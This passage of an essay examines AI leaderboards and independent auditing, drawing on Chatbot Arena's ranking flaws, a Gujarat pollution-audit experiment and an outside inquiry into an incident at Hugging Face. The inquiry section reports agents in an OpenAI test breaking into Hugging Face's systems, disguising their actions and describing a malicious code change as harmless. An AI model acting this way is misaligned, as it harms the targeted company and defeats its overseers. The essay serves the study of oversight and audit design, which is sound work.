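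That comparison would also have helped show how accurate the AI reviewers of the drafts were. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It mostly gave "weak reject" where the human experts gave lower scores, but it found many of the same faults. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish its accuracy, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done as well. Their own papers could have tested whether it recognized good work, much as a planted error tests whether a reviewer notices a fault. One outside tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and the agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

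### Public votes on anonymous answers

Chatbot Arena, a public website, runs the largest blinded comparison of AI models. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents. No AI model judges the answers, and because voters write their own questions, no developer knows them all in advance.

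*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests and found that hiding the names was not enough. The site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. If some versions were better, picking one was sensible, but the company should have tested it again with new votes. Singh and colleagues also report that the version on the leaderboard was not always the one the public could use.

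Companies also received unequal amounts of data. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models that anyone can download shared about 30%. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model can therefore rank higher by learning what this site's visitors ask and like.

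*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that leaderboards based on users' votes measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models do in long tasks with real consequences. This seems right for questions whose answers voters can't check. Someone who asks for a summary of a report she hasn't read can judge it only by how convincing it sounds. For other purposes, such as choosing a pleasant chatbot for casual questions, voters' preferences are close to what matters.

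Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently, limit private tests to perhaps three versions at a time, and retire models from all kinds of developer at the same rate. The first recommendation follows the same rule as the magazine's, which was to count every pair. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and had submitted its own models to the site. They disclose this, and much of their data is public. But some of the data came from Cohere's private access, so outsiders can repeat only part of the analysis.

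## External audits and what makes an auditor independent

In an external audit, a body that the developer doesn't control examines the developer's systems or claims. The researchers who found faults in Chatbot Arena's rankings relied partly on Cohere's private data, and external auditors try to arrange such access deliberately.

A developer can influence an auditor in several ways, so an auditor needs several kinds of independence. This would apply, for example, to an auditor checking Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development.

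- Independence of money means that the auditor earns the same whether it confirms the 26% or reports 12%.
- Independence of access means that the auditor chooses which records to examine, instead of reading the ones Anthropic selects.
- Independence of method means that the auditor decides what counts as leading a task, how to measure it and what to publish.
- Independence of tools means that whatever the auditor uses to read the records doesn't share the faults of the system under audit.

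An auditor can be independent in one way but not in others. A university team with a public grant would not depend on the AI industry for money. But if the team used Claude to read the records and decide who led each task, it would only repeat Anthropic's self-rating. Using a rival company's model would remove some of this dependence, but not the errors that models from different companies share.

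The evaluation company Forum AI is in a similar position because its white paper, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, calls for visible independence from the developer but uses language models as judges. Forum AI has human experts label a set of answers first, then adjusts the judge until it reproduces their labels, so the judge can't change the standard. When assessing whether answers about news were neutral, the judge scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus, on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. Forum AI's tools aren't independent of the AI industry, but the company has at least measured how far they depart from human judgement on one kind of task.

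### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Strong evidence on auditors' financial independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an honest one at a typical plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

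The experiment covered 473 plants and changed the system for about half of them, chosen at random.

1. Chance decided which auditor each plant got.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges never audited this class of plant themselves, so they weren't competing for the same clients.
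4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also measured pollution at some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' readings in both groups. The percentages below are approximate.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
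|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but didn't end them. For dust and soot from boilers, auditors under the old system placed 73% of plants just below the limit, while the colleges found only 19% there. Under the new system, the figures were 39% for the auditors and 14% for the colleges.

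Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations at plants it audited under the new system than at plants it audited under the old one. So the old system's false reports can't have been the work of a few dishonest firms that the experiment happened to exclude.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system about six months after the last audit visits. This result is less certain than the effect on reports, because a few plants under the old system had extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme values, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which face the heaviest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

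The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped. But the bonus began at all these plants at once, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

### What Gujarat can teach AI auditors

Gujarat's old system legally required yearly audits by certified auditors, and plants had to rotate their auditors. These rules weren't enough to make the reports reliable while each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Before the experiment began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Disclosing who paid the auditors wouldn't have been enough either, since everyone already knew.

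AI developers have even more influence over the people who assess them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies take part voluntarily and that evaluators depend on their goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. The paper recommends disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the company. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that this last recommendation matters more than disclosure.

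Random re-checks should also work for AI audits. If an auditor invents readings at ten plants and each plant has a 20% chance of being measured again, the chance that at least one is re-measured is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A second team could likewise repeat a random fifth of an AI auditor's tests, without the auditor knowing in advance which ones.

Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy. Two teams that measure emissions from the same chimney should get similar numbers, but no instrument measures whether a model is safe. Gujarat also had between 34 and 42 audit firms for its 473 plants, enough to assign them at random. Few organizations can audit a leading AI company, and some have worked with that company before.

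The regulator's power mattered too. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once, so an honest report could have serious consequences for a plant. If an AI audit has no consequences, it might make a developer's reports more accurate without making its models safer.

### What each level of access can establish

In Gujarat, plants knew the date of an audit visit in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly for just that day. Similarly, an AI developer that knows an auditor's tests could change how its model responds to them without fixing the underlying fault.

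*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is an early argument for giving auditors more than the ability to send questions to a model. It distinguishes black-box access, which allows only queries, from white-box access to a model's internals and outside-the-box access to records of its development and use. Brundage and colleagues add interviews with staff and records of how the company makes decisions.

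| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | That a particular failure occurs | Whether other failures exist, and what causes them |
| Model internals | Whether the model has harmful abilities that it normally doesn't show | How the company trained and uses the model |
| Training and deployment records | Whether test questions were in the training data, and which decisions led to a fault | Whether the records are complete |
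| Staff and governance records | Who made a decision, and whether the company follows its own policies | Whether people are frank |

Access to a model's internals helps because an auditor who can only ask questions has to guess which ones will cause trouble, and the number of possible questions is effectively unlimited. With the internals, a program can calculate which small changes to a question push the model towards a harmful answer. The auditor can also train the model further. If a model refuses to explain how to attack a computer network, a little extra training can remove the refusal and reveal whether the model has the knowledge.

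*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access, the more limited form. Queries give concrete evidence about the system itself, work regardless of its internals, and carry less risk for the developer than deeper access. The paper calls them the minimum an informative audit needs, and leaves open when an auditor needs more. So it doesn't really contradict Casper and colleagues, because queries can be necessary without being enough.

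But the paper also claims that query results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the auditor tests the version people use. Brundage and colleagues point out that the same model can behave differently after a company relaxes a filter or connects a new tool, so an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want audit reports to state the conditions under which the findings hold, and automatic monitoring to detect when those conditions change.

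The paper also calls for auditors to examine the whole company, not just its public products. An audit limited to those products could correctly find that the company's best-known chatbot is well controlled, yet miss a riskier model that only the company's researchers use. Six months after the paper appeared in January 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into another company's systems. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

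The same paper grades audits by how much confidence they can give, from level 1 to level 4. Level 1 is the best current practice. At level 2, auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

Even a level-4 audit wouldn't show whether the writer's chatbot improves her drafts. The proposal covers claims about safety and security and deliberately leaves out slow effects on society, such as the loss of skills among people who rely on AI. Auditing a claim like Anthropic's 26% would require a different scope but much the same access.

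### How outsiders investigated the Hugging Face incident

The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what an outside inquiry could achieve that summer. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Redwood Research published the same report on its own site, so the two publications count as one inquiry.

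The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted about $400,000 in free credits to use its models to analyse the evidence. The credits probably made OpenAI's own model the natural choice.

OpenAI supplied the records, which on the first visit included about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. It had selected these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they already had, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR says the extra visits substantially deepened its understanding, and praises OpenAI for being forthcoming. But the investigators got this material because OpenAI agreed to share it, and a less willing company could have stopped sharing after two days.

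The investigators could check some of the records they received. They drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. The test was useful because a missing transcript would have left messages with no matching transcript. But OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the test couldn't reveal an event missing from both.

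The investigators had to take other things on trust. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI assured them that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign otherwise. About 7% of the transcripts also contained actions that an agent had deliberately disguised. Every case the investigators found was small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

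OpenAI also had a say in the method. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI requested about whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded how that behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how good its own investigation was. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone after its comments. METR admits it was aware that it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but says it stands by its substantive claims. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the text. Many audits could easily adopt that safeguard.

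### A suspect that read the evidence

The inquiry was least independent in its tools. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for much of the reading, and about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model.

They had little choice, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. A million tokens of ordinary English is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading. Even at one million tokens each, reading 1,300 transcripts would have taken three people more than ten years of full-time work.

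The model made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. It left out a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and one of its reports described differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to some software a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy of the model to review the case, it didn't correct this leniency, and replied that the first copy might have made the agent's behaviour sound too worrying.

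METR found no instance of the model lying in its analysis, but isn't confident it would have noticed. It suspects that the stories in the report may make the agents look more honest or more impressive than they were. The number of messages came from a database and depends much less on the model's judgement than does the account of why agents joined the attack.

The investigators checked the model's work by hand where they could, though short excerpts were hard to interpret without their context. Checking a random sample would have helped measure the error rate. If the model misdescribed 5% of episodes, someone who carefully checked 60 chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. The investigators could also have planted invented episodes of deception in copies of the transcripts and counted how many the model reported. Using a model from another company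 would have provided a further check, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential records.

OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), was published on the same day and also attributes the incident mainly to the internal research model. This agreement adds little independent evidence, because OpenAI held the original records and its report drew partly on the outside inquiry.

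The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, for a fuller investigation, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce its behaviour in similar situations and search its training data for earlier signs of the problem. In this inquiry, the investigators interviewed nine researchers and had most of the transcripts, but they did not have access to the main model or its training data.

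### Objections, laws and promises

Thorough audits are expensive. The Hugging Face inquiry used about $400,000 of computing to examine little more than a week of activity, and it did not cover most questions about the company's safety practices. But a cheap audit can be worthless, as in Gujarat, where the market price of an audit was too low to cover the cost of the measurements. Brundage and colleagues propose limiting costs by matching the audit to the risk. They suggest level 1 as the starting point for leading AI systems and want the most advanced developers to reach level 2 soon.

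Developers also worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or expose a model to theft. The worry is reasonable, and under the proposal, many details would stay confidential. Companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors and to the security firms they hire to try to break into their systems. An AI company could let a few auditors read the most sensitive documents on its premises, publish a shortened report and give the full one to its board. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis they like on a model but can't copy it.

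Brundage and colleagues mention that AI could summarise information too sensitive for auditors to see. If the developer's own model wrote the summary, the auditors would have to trust the system they came to examine, because they couldn't check the summary against the original. An auditor who accepts this arrangement should at least test the model first on documents the auditor already knows.

The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to fix. The proposal calls for official accreditation and for teams that combine specialists from several organisations. Many of its contributors work for bodies that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well but would also benefit from more demand for it. California's auditor registry also addresses the shortage by helping companies and the public to identify auditors. But Gujarat's auditors were all certified, so a list of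 approved auditors won't ensure honest reporting if developers can pick the most lenient one.

The most serious objection is that the developer can refuse. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the LessWrong copy of the Hugging Face report, criticized OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has, imposed by law for serious incidents if companies won't grant it. A legal requirement would stop companies from refusing, but they might then write less down or report fewer incidents. METR's approach keeps companies willing to share information but lets them help set the terms.

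Illinois's SB 315 moves towards compulsory auditing, with annual audits from 2028. Gujarat's audits were annual too, so much will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor and whether anyone re-checks the results. It will also depend on what auditors have to examine. Brundage and colleagues note that two other state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, don't cover harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. An auditor who checked only whether a company obeyed those laws could pass the company without examining such harms.

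Other commitments, such as the White House accord, are voluntary, so they can't force a reluctant company to open its records. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. If the evaluators stay for months, they could notice changes they would miss in a six-day visit and ask for records before anyone has decided which ones are relevant.

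Embedded evaluators could become less independent after months inside a company. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research by Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, which suggests that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat experiment gives some reason to be less pessimistic, because audit firms that had filed false reports for years became much more truthful when the terms of their work changed. But those firms visited a plant for only about three days a year and knew that someone might measure the same chimney again. Embedded evaluators would need a similar check, such as a second body that works outside the company and repeats a random share of their work.
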